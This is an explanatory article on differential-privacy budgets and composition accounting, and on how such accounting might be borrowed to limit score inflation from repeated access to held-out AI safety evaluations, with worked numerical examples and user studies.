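# Privacy-budget accounting and the auditing of access to held-out AI safety evaluations

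## What are a privacy budget and a held-out safety evaluation?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a data set while revealing very little about any single record in it. A held-out evaluation is a test of an AI model whose questions the developer keeps out of training, so that the score estimates how the model behaves on new cases. In both fields, people repeatedly query a fixed data set that someone else holds, and each answer reveals a little about its contents. Answers about hospital records may add up to one patient's diagnosis. With a safety test, the answers are scores, and a developer who sees enough of them may end up with a model that does better on the hidden questions than on new cases.

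Privacy researchers handle their version of the difficulty by assigning a number to each answer the data holder gives and adding up the numbers. The data holder stops answering once the total reaches a limit fixed beforehand, called the privacy budget. Auditors of AI safety tests might want to borrow this method, so it is worth being exact about what the total measures.

### Why exact answers give people away

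Totals over a large database can reveal information about one person. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives a small example. Suppose an outsider knows that Mr X is in a medical database. The outsider asks how many people in it carry the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X carry it. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether Mr X carries the trait.

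Monitoring the queries and refusing any that would complete such a pair is not a reliable defence. A refusal can itself reveal the secret, as Dwork and Roth point out, and if people can phrase their queries freely enough, there may be no procedure that recognises every dangerous pair. They also prove that, whatever the protective technique, "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". So in practice a data holder has to make the answers somewhat less accurate and also limit their number. Differential privacy provides a common measure for the two.

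### The definition

Call two data sets neighbours if one contains everything in the other plus a single further record. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a paper from 2006, define a randomised procedure M as ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

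Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. A smaller ε means better protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so a result that had a 10% chance without someone's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) still gives this inequality, and presents it as the achievable replacement for an older, impossible goal, that a database should reveal nothing about anyone.

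The probabilities come from the procedure's own random choices, so a procedure that always returns the same output for the same data cannot satisfy the definition for any finite ε unless it ignores the data. Privacy in this sense is a property of the procedure that produces an answer, so nobody can determine it from the answer alone.

Differential privacy limits what can be learned about a person from including their record, but it does not hide facts about the population. If a medical study establishes that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may then charge a smoker more. Differential privacy does not count this as a loss, since the insurer would have learned the same thing had that smoker stayed out of the study. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), gives an example of the loss that does count. If a study without a certain woman's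 data would lead her insurer to put her risk of dying next year at 3%, then a study that includes her data, run at ε = 0.01, can raise the estimate to 3.03% at most.

### Noise on a single count

The standard way to meet the definition for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number to the true count and publishes the sum. The random number comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal curve. Its density at y is proportional to e^(−|y|/λ), where λ is the scale. The mechanism sets the scale to the query's sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that one record can change the answer. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so the scale for a count is 1/ε.

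At ε = 0.1, the noise therefore has a scale of 10. The standard deviation of a Laplace distribution is √2 times its scale, or about 14 here. Roughly 63% of published counts will be within 10 of the true count, and about 5% will be off by more than 30.

An example shows why this amount of noise is enough. Suppose the true count is 130 with Mr X's record and 129 without it, and the data holder publishes 137. The published figure is 7 away from 130 and 8 away from 129, so its probability density is proportional to e^(−0.7) if he is in the data and e^(−0.8) if he is not. The ratio is e^0.1, the most the definition permits. No other published figure could give a ratio further from 1, because the two true counts differ by at most 1. An outsider who tries the subtraction trick is looking for a difference of 1, but the difference between two such noisy counts has a standard deviation of 20.

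The noise does not depend on the number of records, as Dwork and colleagues stress, so it reduces accuracy much more in small data sets than in large ones. An error of 14 ruins a count in a file of 100 people. In a random sample of 100,000 people, half of whom have some trait, sampling error already shifts the count by about 158 in either direction, so the added noise makes little difference. Nissim and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a data set with 1/ε records or fewer will yield almost nothing useful. At ε = 0.1, that means ten records or fewer.

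### The budget

Noise that protects a single answer well gives poor protection over a long series of answers. Someone who can ask the same question repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, can average the replies to cancel out most of the noise. After 800 repetitions at ε = 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of half a person, and the subtraction trick starts to work again. The data holder can store the first noisy answer and return it whenever the question is repeated, as John D. Cook's *What is a privacy budget?* suggests, and then count it against the privacy budget only once. This does little against someone who asks many slightly different questions.

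*Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) defines the privacy budget as the largest ε that a database may reach in answering queries. The rules for totalling privacy loss across queries are called composition, and the simplest rule adds the ε of every query. Under that rule, the curator, the person or program that holds the data, refuses the first query that would take the total over the budget. The privacy guarantee then covers the whole exchange, even when the analyst chose each query based on earlier answers.

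Nissim and colleagues give the example of a privacy budget of ε = 0.1. An analyst who spends all of it on one query can ask nothing more, while one who spends 0.01 and then 0.02 has 0.07 left. Spending less on a query makes its answer noisier. A count at ε = 0.01 carries noise with a standard deviation of about 141, ten times that of a count at ε = 0.1. The analyst must choose between a few accurate answers and many noisy ones before knowing which questions will matter.

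The size of the budget is a policy choice that the mathematics does not determine. An institution may take it from a regulation, its own rules or common practice. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, but a lack of standards has made vendors' promises hard to judge. NIST has published guidelines for evaluating those promises.

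### Held-out evaluations

To test whether a model has learned something general, machine learning researchers have long divided their data in two. They fit the model on one part, the training set, and score it on the other, the holdout or test set. A held-out safety evaluation applies the same method to dangerous or unwanted behaviour. It has n test items, each a single question, task or scenario, and the score is usually the share of items on which the model behaves badly, or well.

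One example is AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its safety test for chat systems covers twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private prompts for the official test. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers wrote more than twice the number of prompts required, and the pool was then split into the public and private sets. The tester feeds the prompts to the system and records its responses, and a set of specialised evaluator models flags those that violate the standard. MLCommons' *Technical Users* states that a company may use its online practice results internally, but may publish results under the MLCommons name only if they come from the official test on the complete private set.

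Frontier developers have the most at stake in such tests. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The law requires the larger developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Long before deployment, a developer will have many checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and can run the test on any of them.

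### When a score is an honest estimate

If a finished model misbehaves on a fraction p of all prompts of a certain kind, each prompt picked at random from that kind has a probability p of revealing a failure. The model's score, the fraction of n such prompts on which it fails, is therefore an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that its expected value is exactly p. The score is about as likely to be too low as too high by chance, and its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks as n grows. For a true failure rate of 5% and 12,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points.

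All of this assumes that nobody chose the model by its results on these n prompts. Suppose a developer has twenty checkpoints, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 hidden items. The standard error of each score is about 0.7 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the twenty will show a failure rate of around 3.7%. The developer keeps that checkpoint and reports its score, but it would still fail 5% of the time on fresh items. This gap arises even though the developer has not read any of the items or done anything most engineers would think improper. Real checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, which makes the gap smaller.

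A statistician can correct for choosing the best of twenty models if the twenty were fixed in advance. Correcting is harder when each score influences what the developer builds next. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes how this happens in machine learning competitions, where a better score encourages a team to continue with its current approach and a worse one leads it to try another. Once the team changes the model in response to a score, the model depends on the holdout data, and the usual justification for trusting the next score no longer holds. Hardt also gives the example of a company's internal benchmark, which engineers use repeatedly to select models and tune settings. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the difficulty comes from the analyses the analyst would have run if the data had been different. The number of these analyses can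 grow exponentially with the number of rounds of adaptation, and no list made beforehand contains them all.

They illustrate this with a simulation by the statistician David Freedman, in which the explanatory variables are unrelated to the outcome. When the analyst fits an equation, drops the variables that look unimportant and fits it again on the same data, the second fit shows statistically significant relationships.

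### Two senses of "sensitive"

People call evaluation data sensitive for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is validity. Google DeepMind (2026) warns that a model that has seen the questions in advance can get inflated scores, and that policymakers and companies then have no grounds to trust the benchmark. A test item may be harmless, such as a sum or a riddle, and need to be secret only because it is on the test. A new item of the same kind can replace it.

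The other reason is that some questions are dangerous in themselves. A question about making a pathogen more transmissible, especially one with an expert's model answer, could help somebody do harm even after it is retired from the test. Senate Bill 53 lets developers redact such material from their published documents to protect public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

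The two properties come apart in practice. AILuminate's practice prompts deal with weapons and self-harm and are public all the same, while a hidden arithmetic test is secret and harmless. They also call for different precautions. Validity is at risk from whoever shapes the model, and it can wear away slowly, over many scores that each look trivial. Hazard is at risk from any ill-disposed outsider, and one item may be enough, so a running total of evaluation runs is the wrong instrument for it. Access controls and vetting are closer to the mark. Any borrowing from privacy accounting concerns validity alone. (The "sensitivity" that sets the scale of Laplace noise is a third thing, a number belonging to a query.)

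### What the comparison depends on

In theory, the two problems are closely analogous. Test items correspond to personal records, evaluation runs to queries, and the test's owner to the curator. The developer should learn how the model behaves in general but as little as possible about the particular test items, just as differential privacy lets an analyst learn about a population while limiting what they learn about any individual. As Dwork and colleagues make explicit, limiting the information an analyst receives about the data also limits how far the analyst can overfit to them.

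But the resemblance does not by itself supply a number to record. Test owners commonly report exact scores. If the model's answers and the grading are fixed, an exact score involves no randomness and so has no finite ε. A ledger of such scores would need some other unit. It is also unclear whether keeping one would matter. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recalls that statistical doctrine called for locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning practitioners did the opposite and their benchmarks have still worked, in some sense.

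The comparison therefore works only if repeated evaluation leaks information about the test items and someone can measure or at least bound the leak. Keeping an account of the leak would be pointless if it were negligible, and impossible if nobody could estimate its size.

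## How is privacy spending added up over many queries?

When answers are differentially private, each comes with its own ε, so an accountant can at least bound the leak. There are several valid rules for adding up these values, and their totals can differ a good deal. For example, if an analyst asks 100 counting queries about one data set, each answered with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the total ε is 10, about 5.9 or about 5.3, depending on the rule.

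### Basic composition

Under basic composition the total is the plain sum:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

In the example, the total is 100 × 0.1 = 10. One record changes the probability of each answer by a factor of at most e^0.1. If the noise in each answer is independent, the probability of a list of 100 answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so one record can change it by a factor of at most (e^0.1)^100 = e^10, or about 22,000.

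A factor of 22,000 is barely a guarantee, but no smaller factor would hold for every possible list of answers. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows why. Suppose Mr X's record adds 1 to all 100 counts and the noise happens to be positive every time. Each answer then favours his presence by the full factor of e^0.1, and together they favour it by e^10. The total has to be 10 only because the promise must cover this event, even though the chance of positive noise in all 100 answers is 2^−100, less than one in 10^30.

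### Allowing a small chance of failure

To get a smaller total, the data holder has to make a slightly weaker promise, which includes a second number, δ (delta):

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Roughly, δ is the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. The definition doesn't limit how large the loss can be when that happens. For example, a procedure that published the entire data set one time in 100,000, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. So δ has to be tiny, and Steinke suggests a millionth or less.

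The example uses δ = 0.00001, and a failure here is much less serious than publishing everything. Basic composition still applies to the same 100 answers, so the loss cannot exceed 10 even if the failure occurs.

### Advanced composition

The privacy loss of a single answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the record. In the earlier example, the true count was 130 with Mr X and 129 without him, and a published count of 137 had a loss of 0.1. If the data holder had published 125, the loss would have been −0.1, because 125 is closer to 129 than to 130. That answer would have been evidence that Mr X was absent, even though he was present. Over 100 answers, much of the evidence for his presence is cancelled out by evidence against it.

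Steinke quantifies the cancelling by bounding the average loss of an ε-differentially private answer at ε²/2 and its variance at ε². For the 100 queries, the total loss has a mean of at most 0.5 and a standard deviation of at most 1, so a loss of 10 would be more than nine standard deviations above the mean.

The advanced composition theorem, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, turns this observation into a guarantee. For k queries with the same ε, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it as

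ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The square-root term allows for privacy loss above the average by chance, and the other term allows for the average loss itself. With δ = 0.00001, ln(1/δ) is 11.51. The square-root term is 0.1 × √(200 × 11.51) = 4.80, and the average-loss term is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105 = 1.05, for a total of 5.85.

### Zero-concentrated and Rényi accounting

The drift term in that formula is about twice as large as it needs to be: it allows 0.0105 per query, while the average loss is at most 0.005. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Bun and Steinke (2016) introduced in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, removes the slack and also makes the bookkeeping simpler. It measures a procedure by a number ρ (rho). If Z is the privacy loss, the procedure must satisfy, for every pair of neighbouring data sets and every t ≥ 0,

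average of e^(tZ) ≤ e^(t(t + 1)ρ)

When t is large, big losses dominate the average on the left, so the condition requires them to be very rare. The tail of the loss cannot be heavier than that of a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. Exponentials are convenient because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The exponents therefore add, as do the values of ρ.

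The accountant converts each ε into ρ = ε²/2, adds the ρ values, and converts the sum back at the end:

ε_total = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

In the example, each query adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the total, so 100 queries add up to 0.5. Converting this total back to ε gives 0.5 + 2√(0.5 × 11.51) = 0.5 + 4.80 = 5.30. Making δ ten times smaller would raise ε only to 5.76.

Rényi differential privacy uses the same averages but sets a separate bound for each value of t. The accountant adds up the bounds at each t, then uses the t that gives the smallest ε. Zero-concentrated accounting is the special case where a single ρ covers every t.

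*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) quotes a later version of the advanced theorem with a sharper drift term that also gives 5.30, so the drop from 5.85 does not require the new definition. The new definition helps more when the noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. For a count, each query answered with normal noise of variance σ² uses ρ = 1/(2σ²). If the data holder replaced the Laplace noise with normal noise of the same variance, 200, the 100 queries would use ρ = 0.25 in total, which converts to a total ε of 3.64.

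The advantage over basic composition depends on the number of queries. The table shows totals for queries at ε = 0.1 each, with δ = 0.00001 for the advanced and zero-concentrated rules.

| Queries | Basic | Advanced (2010) | Zero-concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.62 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 | 5.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | 20.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 | 98 |

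Up to 25 queries, basic composition gives the smallest total. An accountant can use the lower figure, as in Steinke's general theorem. Over a long series, the allowance for bad luck grows with the square root of the number of queries, while the drift grows in proportion to the number of queries. By 10,000 queries, the drift is the larger part of the total.

None of these totals is small, since an ε of 5.3 still allows one record to change a probability by a factor of 200. To keep the total ε for 100 queries within 1, an analyst could use an ε of 0.01 per query under basic composition or about 0.02 under zero-concentrated accounting, which therefore requires about half as much noise.

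### What is free and what is charged once

Processing a released answer uses no more of the privacy budget, provided that the processing does not go back to the data. An analyst can round the answer, average it with other released answers or train a model on it without revealing more about the records than the released answers already did. Returning a stored answer is the simplest case.

When queries use disjoint sets of records, their combined ε is the largest ε among them. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) computes the average speed of New York taxi rides for each hour of the day. Each ride belongs to one hour, so adding or removing a ride affects only one of the 24 averages. If each average has an ε of 0.1, the combined ε is 0.1 rather than 2.4.

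The reduction in privacy loss depends on what counts as a neighbouring data set. Some authors call two data sets neighbours if they differ only in the contents of one record. Changing the time of a ride can then move it to another hour and affect two hourly averages, which doubles the privacy loss.

### When the analyst sets ε along the way

All the rules above let the analyst choose each query based on earlier answers. But until 2016, as Rogers and colleagues point out, every known composition theorem required the analyst to fix the number of queries and all the ε values beforehand, a condition that people generally overlooked. In practice, analysts constantly break this condition by choosing a larger ε after an answer comes back too noisy to use, or by stopping once they find what they were looking for.

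Plain addition still works in this case. The loss from a query can never exceed that query's ε, whatever came before, so the running sum is always a valid upper bound. The advanced formula fails because it guarantees only that the loss will probably be below the total after a number of queries fixed in advance. Rogers and colleagues construct an adversary who watches the running loss and stops when it is unusually high. This works because a loss that is very unlikely after any particular query is more likely to occur at some point in the series.

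They propose two devices for this situation:

- A privacy filter enforces a cap that the data holder sets beforehand. Before each query, it checks the ε values spent so far together with the one requested, and either lets the query run or halts the analysis. With probability at least 1 − δ, it halts before the loss exceeds the cap.
- A privacy odometer has no cap. After each query it reports an upper bound on the loss so far, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of its readings are correct.

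Their filter matches advanced composition in how it grows, but its constants are worse. By its formula, the 100 queries of the example would need a cap of about 8. Whitehouse and colleagues later eliminated the difference. Their filter allows the next query only if

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½Σε²

stays within the cap, where Σε² is the sum of the squared ε values, including the one requested. For the example Σε² is 1 and the expression comes to 5.30, the same as if the analyst had fixed everything in advance. With a cap of 5.3, an analyst who has asked 50 queries at 0.1 has used half of the allowance. The other half will pay for 12 more queries at 0.2, or 200 more at 0.05.

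Rogers and colleagues prove that in some settings any odometer must give looser bounds than a filter, though the unavoidable loss is small and grows extremely slowly with the size of the data set. The constants were a bigger problem in practice, since for a data set of 10,000 records their advanced odometer would read about 10.3 after the 100 queries, which is worse than adding up the ε values. Whitehouse and colleagues' odometers are tighter. One kind is as tight as advanced composition at a single moment chosen beforehand, and another is nearly as tight at every moment.

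*Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) describes how odometers for Rényi accounting run several filters with different caps side by side. They report the lowest cap that the spending has not yet passed, so the reading rises in steps.

If the analyst fixes the plan in advance, an accountant can compute the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically and get a tighter total than any of the formulas above. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that this method generally gives invalid bounds once the analyst also chooses the privacy parameters along the way. For that case, the tightest general bounds known come from zero-concentrated accounting and a closely related method based on normal noise. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that the numerical method fails even for the standard technique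 in private machine learning, which adds normal noise to computations on random samples of the data.

### Growing data and many users

A company that trains models on its customers' data has many analysts, and new records arrive daily. If it keeps one privacy budget for the entire stream, it must permanently stop using the stream once the budget runs out, including records that nobody has used. Sage, a machine learning platform that Lécuyer and colleagues built at Columbia University, avoids this by splitting the stream into blocks, such as one day's records, and keeping a separate budget for each block. It deducts a model's privacy loss only from the budgets of the blocks used to train and check that model.

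Suppose the ceiling is ε = 1 and each day's data forms one block. One team trains a model on data from Monday to Wednesday at ε = 0.3, another uses Monday to Thursday at 0.5, and someone computes a statistic from Thursday alone at 0.2. The Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday blocks have then each used 0.8, and Thursday's has used 0.7. The privacy loss for the whole stream is the largest of these, 0.8, because each record is in only one block. A single budget for the whole stream would add up all three queries, reach 1.0 and allow no more. Sage permanently retires any block that reaches the ceiling, but Friday's block starts with a full budget, so the company never runs out as long as data arrives fast enough.

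Here, choosing which blocks of data to query also determines ε for each block, because a query uses its full ε on the blocks it reads and none on the others. The analyst may make this choice after seeing earlier results, so Lécuyer and colleagues rely on Rogers and colleagues' proof that simply adding the ε values remains valid when they are chosen this way.

Older methods could also keep separate accounts for blocks, but only by splitting each query into one query per block and adding noise to every piece. A total over 25 blocks would then carry five times as much noise as a total with noise added once. In tests on 37 million taxi rides, confirming that a simple model met its accuracy target with this splitting took about ten times as much data for blocks of 500,000 rides, and almost 100 times as much for blocks of 100,000.

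Lécuyer and colleagues also simulated a company's workload with a ceiling of ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 for the entire stream. The older methods could handle at most 0.5 new models an hour. Sage handled 0.7 an hour and released them within a day.

The guarantee in these tests covers single events, such as one taxi ride or one click on an advertisement, so someone with many records in the stream gets much less protection. Bun and Steinke showed that ρ grows with the square of the number of records in a group, which makes it 100 times as large for a person with ten records. Sage could instead give each user a block. It would then gain new budget only when new users joined, and Lécuyer and colleagues doubt that a mature company would add users fast enough.

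### Why analysts who share answers need one account

The composition rules apply regardless of who asks the questions. If ten analysts each ask for the count that includes Mr X, at ε = 0.1 and with fresh noise, each analyst's account shows 0.1. When they average their answers, the standard deviation of the noise falls from about 14 to 4.5, and the combined privacy loss may be as high as 1.0. A company can keep separate accounts in Sage for different developers, but Lécuyer and colleagues say it must be willing to assume that the developers will not collude.

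A pooled account should be kept in ρ. If two analysts each run the 100 queries, each has a total ε of 5.3. Adding their ρ values gives 1, which converts to a combined ε of 7.8. Adding their ε values instead gives 10.6, which overstates the loss.

Commercial services face the same problem when one customer can open many accounts. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) examines services that answer questions by searching a shared store of documents and promise a certain ε per account. If the noise is normally distributed, the combined leak grows with the square root of the number of colluding accounts, so 100 accounts leak on the order of ten times the promised ε.

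One remedy is to cap the total privacy budget as well as each analyst's. *DProvDB* (2023) does this for analysts who are legally forbidden to share answers, in case they share them anyway. However, *Big Bird* (2025), on privacy budgets for measuring online advertising, finds that individual budgets and common limits can interact in a way that lets a single party learn more than its own budget permits, even if nobody colludes.

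Another remedy is to coordinate the noise. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) calls a system collusion-resistant if the privacy loss from any group of analysts pooling their answers is no more than the largest budget in the group. For a single count, the data holder can achieve this by preparing the most accurate answer anyone may have, then adding more noise to it for analysts with smaller budgets. By the rule on processing released answers, someone who holds both versions learns nothing more about the data than the accurate one reveals. This works only if one data holder produces all the answers and keeps track of the noise in each.

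## How does a fixed budget change each stage of an analysis?

Ordinary data analysis is hard to plan because the analyst looks at the data, forms an idea and looks again. With a fixed budget, the analyst has to make many decisions before the first look.

Suppose a researcher can query a survey of 10,000 tenants, 500 in each of 20 towns. The researcher wants to build a model that predicts who falls behind on rent, and to publish the number of tenants in arrears in each town. The curator allows a total ε of 1, uses basic composition and adds Laplace noise to every count. If the researcher used the whole budget on the town table, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of only 1.4, because each tenant lives in one town and the 20 counts together use no more of the budget than a single count would. If about 50 of each town's 500 tenants are in arrears, the sampling error is nearly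 7, so the noise would hardly matter. But the researcher will want to do a lot of work with the data before producing the table.

In interviews for *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023), Sarathy, Song and colleagues watched 19 practitioners who were new to differential privacy use DP Creator, a prototype tool for releasing differentially private statistics. The participants were nine social science researchers and ten administrators of data archives. Nine of the 19 played a depositor, who holds the raw data and publishes statistics from it, and the other ten played an analyst, who sees only noisy answers. Some of the authors had helped design the tool. With so few participants, the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

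### Cleaning the data

A researcher normally begins by counting the blanks in each column, checking how the survey coded its answers and fixing obvious errors. Under a budget, each of these checks is a query. Counting the blanks in ten columns at ε = 0.02 each uses a fifth of the tenant survey's budget. The noise in each count has a standard deviation of 71, so the researcher would notice a half-empty column but could miss one with 30 blanks.

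Averages and totals also require a range for each variable, because the range determines how much one record can change the result. The analyst cannot take the lowest and highest values directly from the data, since those values belong to particular people. The range, such as 0 to 110 for age, has to come from general knowledge. A range that is too wide adds noise, and one that is too narrow cuts off real values and biases the result.

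One analyst in Sarathy and colleagues' study had worked with similar data for a month but could not tell whether a key variable ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Entering 100 when the true maximum is 1 makes the noise in an average a hundred times larger than necessary. The analyst set the upper bound too high and got a histogram that was impossible to interpret. In real use, a second attempt would have consumed more of the budget. The range affects accuracy but not privacy loss, yet another participant deliberately entered a wide range for income, thinking that the extra noise would protect a sensitive variable.

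Depositors can see the raw data, but any decision they base on it, including how they fill in missing values, should also count against the privacy budget. The prototype could not calculate how much of the budget these decisions used, so the research team encouraged depositors not to look at their own data.

The US Census Bureau starts its accounting later. Its TopDown algorithm, which Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) describe in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, takes the final, edited census file as its input, so cleaning uses none of the privacy budget. The privacy guarantee therefore does not cover any influence that one household's answers had on the editing of another's.

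An analyst who cannot inspect the data depends on its documentation. Sarathy and colleagues recommend that depositors describe the coding, categories and plausible range of every variable before anyone queries the data. They also suggest first using a little of the budget to publish basic facts such as the number of records. One analyst saw that a histogram might be off by 300 people per bar, but did not know whether the data set held a thousand records or ten million.

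### Exploring

Next the researcher would normally draw plots, perhaps dozens, to see what is worth studying. Drawing ten histograms of the tenant survey, at ε = 0.02 each, uses another 0.2 of the budget. Each bar again has noise with a standard deviation of 71, which is tolerable for a group of 1,000 tenants but nearly hides a group of 100.

Analysts in the interviews expected a budget to make exploration difficult. "Hard to explore something with a budget," one of them said, because the budget might run out before the purpose of the exploration became clear. This analyst would have preferred fake data that showed how the real data set was organised. Another said they would ideally know their outcome before they began.

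An analyst with a fixed privacy budget has to list the questions in advance and decide how accurate each answer needs to be. This may improve some research, because it discourages people from searching a data set until something looks significant. It may also prevent analysts from noticing an error or a pattern that nobody thought to ask about. Sarathy and colleagues raise both possibilities and leave the matter open.

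### Spending a little, then more

*Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (Nanayakkara, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid fixing the accuracy of every answer beforehand. The analyst first asks each question at a small ε and sees the estimate with error bars, then uses more of the budget to measure again only where the error is too large. The software combines the new answer with the earlier ones, giving more weight to the more precise answers.

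Suppose an analyst asks for a count at ε = 0.3, finds it too noisy and asks again at 0.6. Using only the second answer leaves noise with a standard deviation of 2.4, and combining both answers reduces it to 2.1. A single query at 0.9 would have reduced it to 1.6. With Laplace noise, then, an analyst who doesn't know the required accuracy at the start gets a noisier result for the same total budget. With normal noise and a budget measured in ρ, the combined answers are as accurate as a single query that uses the whole budget.

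Fourteen people with experience of quantitative analysis tested the method. Most of them knew little about differential privacy. Each participant worked with samples of 1,000 records from three data sets, on census demographics, hospital visits and student evaluations. For each data set they answered four questions, three asking for a count and one asking whether a count was above a threshold. They could distribute up to six further measurements, at ε = 0.3 each, among the four questions. More accurate answers earned a larger bonus, up to $10 per data set.

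Participants earned $6.06 per data set on average. Their gain over answering without seeing any estimates was 59% of the gain expected from an ideal reasoner, who reads the charts perfectly and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Of the 41% they missed, 37 percentage points came from how they interpreted and reported the estimates, and only 4 from how they distributed the measurements. The ranges that participants were supposed to be 95% sure of contained the true count 68% of the time.

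The 4 points make the budgeting look better than it was, because distributing the measurements well could add little in this task. Participants missed 47% of what good budgeting could have added. Their choices did better than the average random distribution in 55% of cases, which is not much more often than chance would. They also left some measurements unused in 11 of the 42 cases, and one participant forgot about them.

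The study is also a limited test of exploration, because the researchers supplied the questions, so participants never had to use any of the budget to find out what to ask.

### Choosing and tuning a model

After cleaning and exploration, the researcher with the tenant survey has ε = 0.6 left. Without a budget, an analyst would fit several kinds of model, try dozens of settings for each and keep whichever predicted best. Here, training four candidate models at ε = 0.1 each uses 0.4, and the researcher will discard three of them. Dividing the same 0.4 among fifty settings would allow 0.008 for each, and the noise would probably hide any difference between them.

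Scoring the candidates uses more of the privacy budget, unless the researcher reserved some tenants for scoring before training began. In that case, the reserved tenants contribute only to the scores and the others only to the models, so the privacy losses from scoring and training are not added together.

Choosing among existing models, such as ones others trained on public data, can use much less of the privacy budget. The curator counts each model's correct predictions, adds noise to every count and announces only which model has the highest noisy count. Dwork and Roth show that this uses the ε of a single query, however many models are compared. The researcher doesn't learn the winning model's score or how close the others came.

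The researcher therefore needs a short list of candidates and sensible settings before querying the survey. Similar public or synthetic data can help with both, and practising on it uses none of the budget.

### Releasing the results

The researcher now has 0.2 left for the town table. The noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 7, which is as large as the sampling error and five times what it would have been if the table had come first. If a journal referee asks for the same table by age group, no budget is left to produce it. Researchers have to reserve budget for such requests when they plan the analysis.

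Interview participants were unsure how to report a noisy statistic in an article, or whether they would still need to request the exact one. They also doubted that the tool would help other researchers replicate published studies, partly because of the noise and partly because researchers often don't publish their intermediate steps. They were more hopeful about releasing summary figures to the public from data that is now closed, and several found the noise smaller than they had expected.

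### Who should control the budget

DP Creator lets the depositor control the total privacy budget and prompts them to leave some of it for future analysts, who cannot change the amount they receive. A depositor who uses much of the budget on the first release therefore limits what everyone else can learn, perhaps years later.

Many depositors did not want this responsibility. They generally trusted the algorithms, but they worried that a wrong choice of their own would expose somebody and that they would be held liable. One archivist wanted legal advice before offering the tool to researchers.

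Sarathy and colleagues suggest that privacy officers, or the review boards that already approve research on people, could set the total budget and divide it among groups of researchers, though they would need considerable training. It is not yet clear how privacy law applies to the choice of ε. They also ask whether the method would favour technical experts by replacing an analyst's judgement with a tool whose workings few users can inspect.

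### Planning at full scale: the 2020 US census

At the Census Bureau, a committee of officials made these decisions for the redistricting data, which states use to redraw their electoral districts. In June 2021, the Census Bureau (2021) announced that its Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee had set a total ε of 19.61, with 17.14 for the file on people and 2.47 for the file on housing units.

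According to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), the first four sets of demonstration data used a total privacy-loss budget of 4.5, which the bureau always expected to raise. After more than 600 experimental runs, the committee chose 12.2 for the next set. Users then asked for better figures on race and ethnicity, small towns, tribal areas and housing occupancy, and the committee raised the total again.

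The demonstration files applied the method to 2010 census records, so users could compare the results with published figures. This let the bureau tune its algorithm without spending any of the 2020 budget. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* describes the bureau's target: in any area of at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within five percentage points of the enumerated figure at least 95% of the time.

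The bureau measured its budget in ρ and divided it among nested geographic levels. For the file on people, its published settings gave about 35% of the ρ to states, 11% to counties, 17% to census tracts, 31% to block groups, 4% to individual blocks and the rest to national figures. The budget did not cover state population totals, which determine seats in Congress, because the bureau published them without noise.

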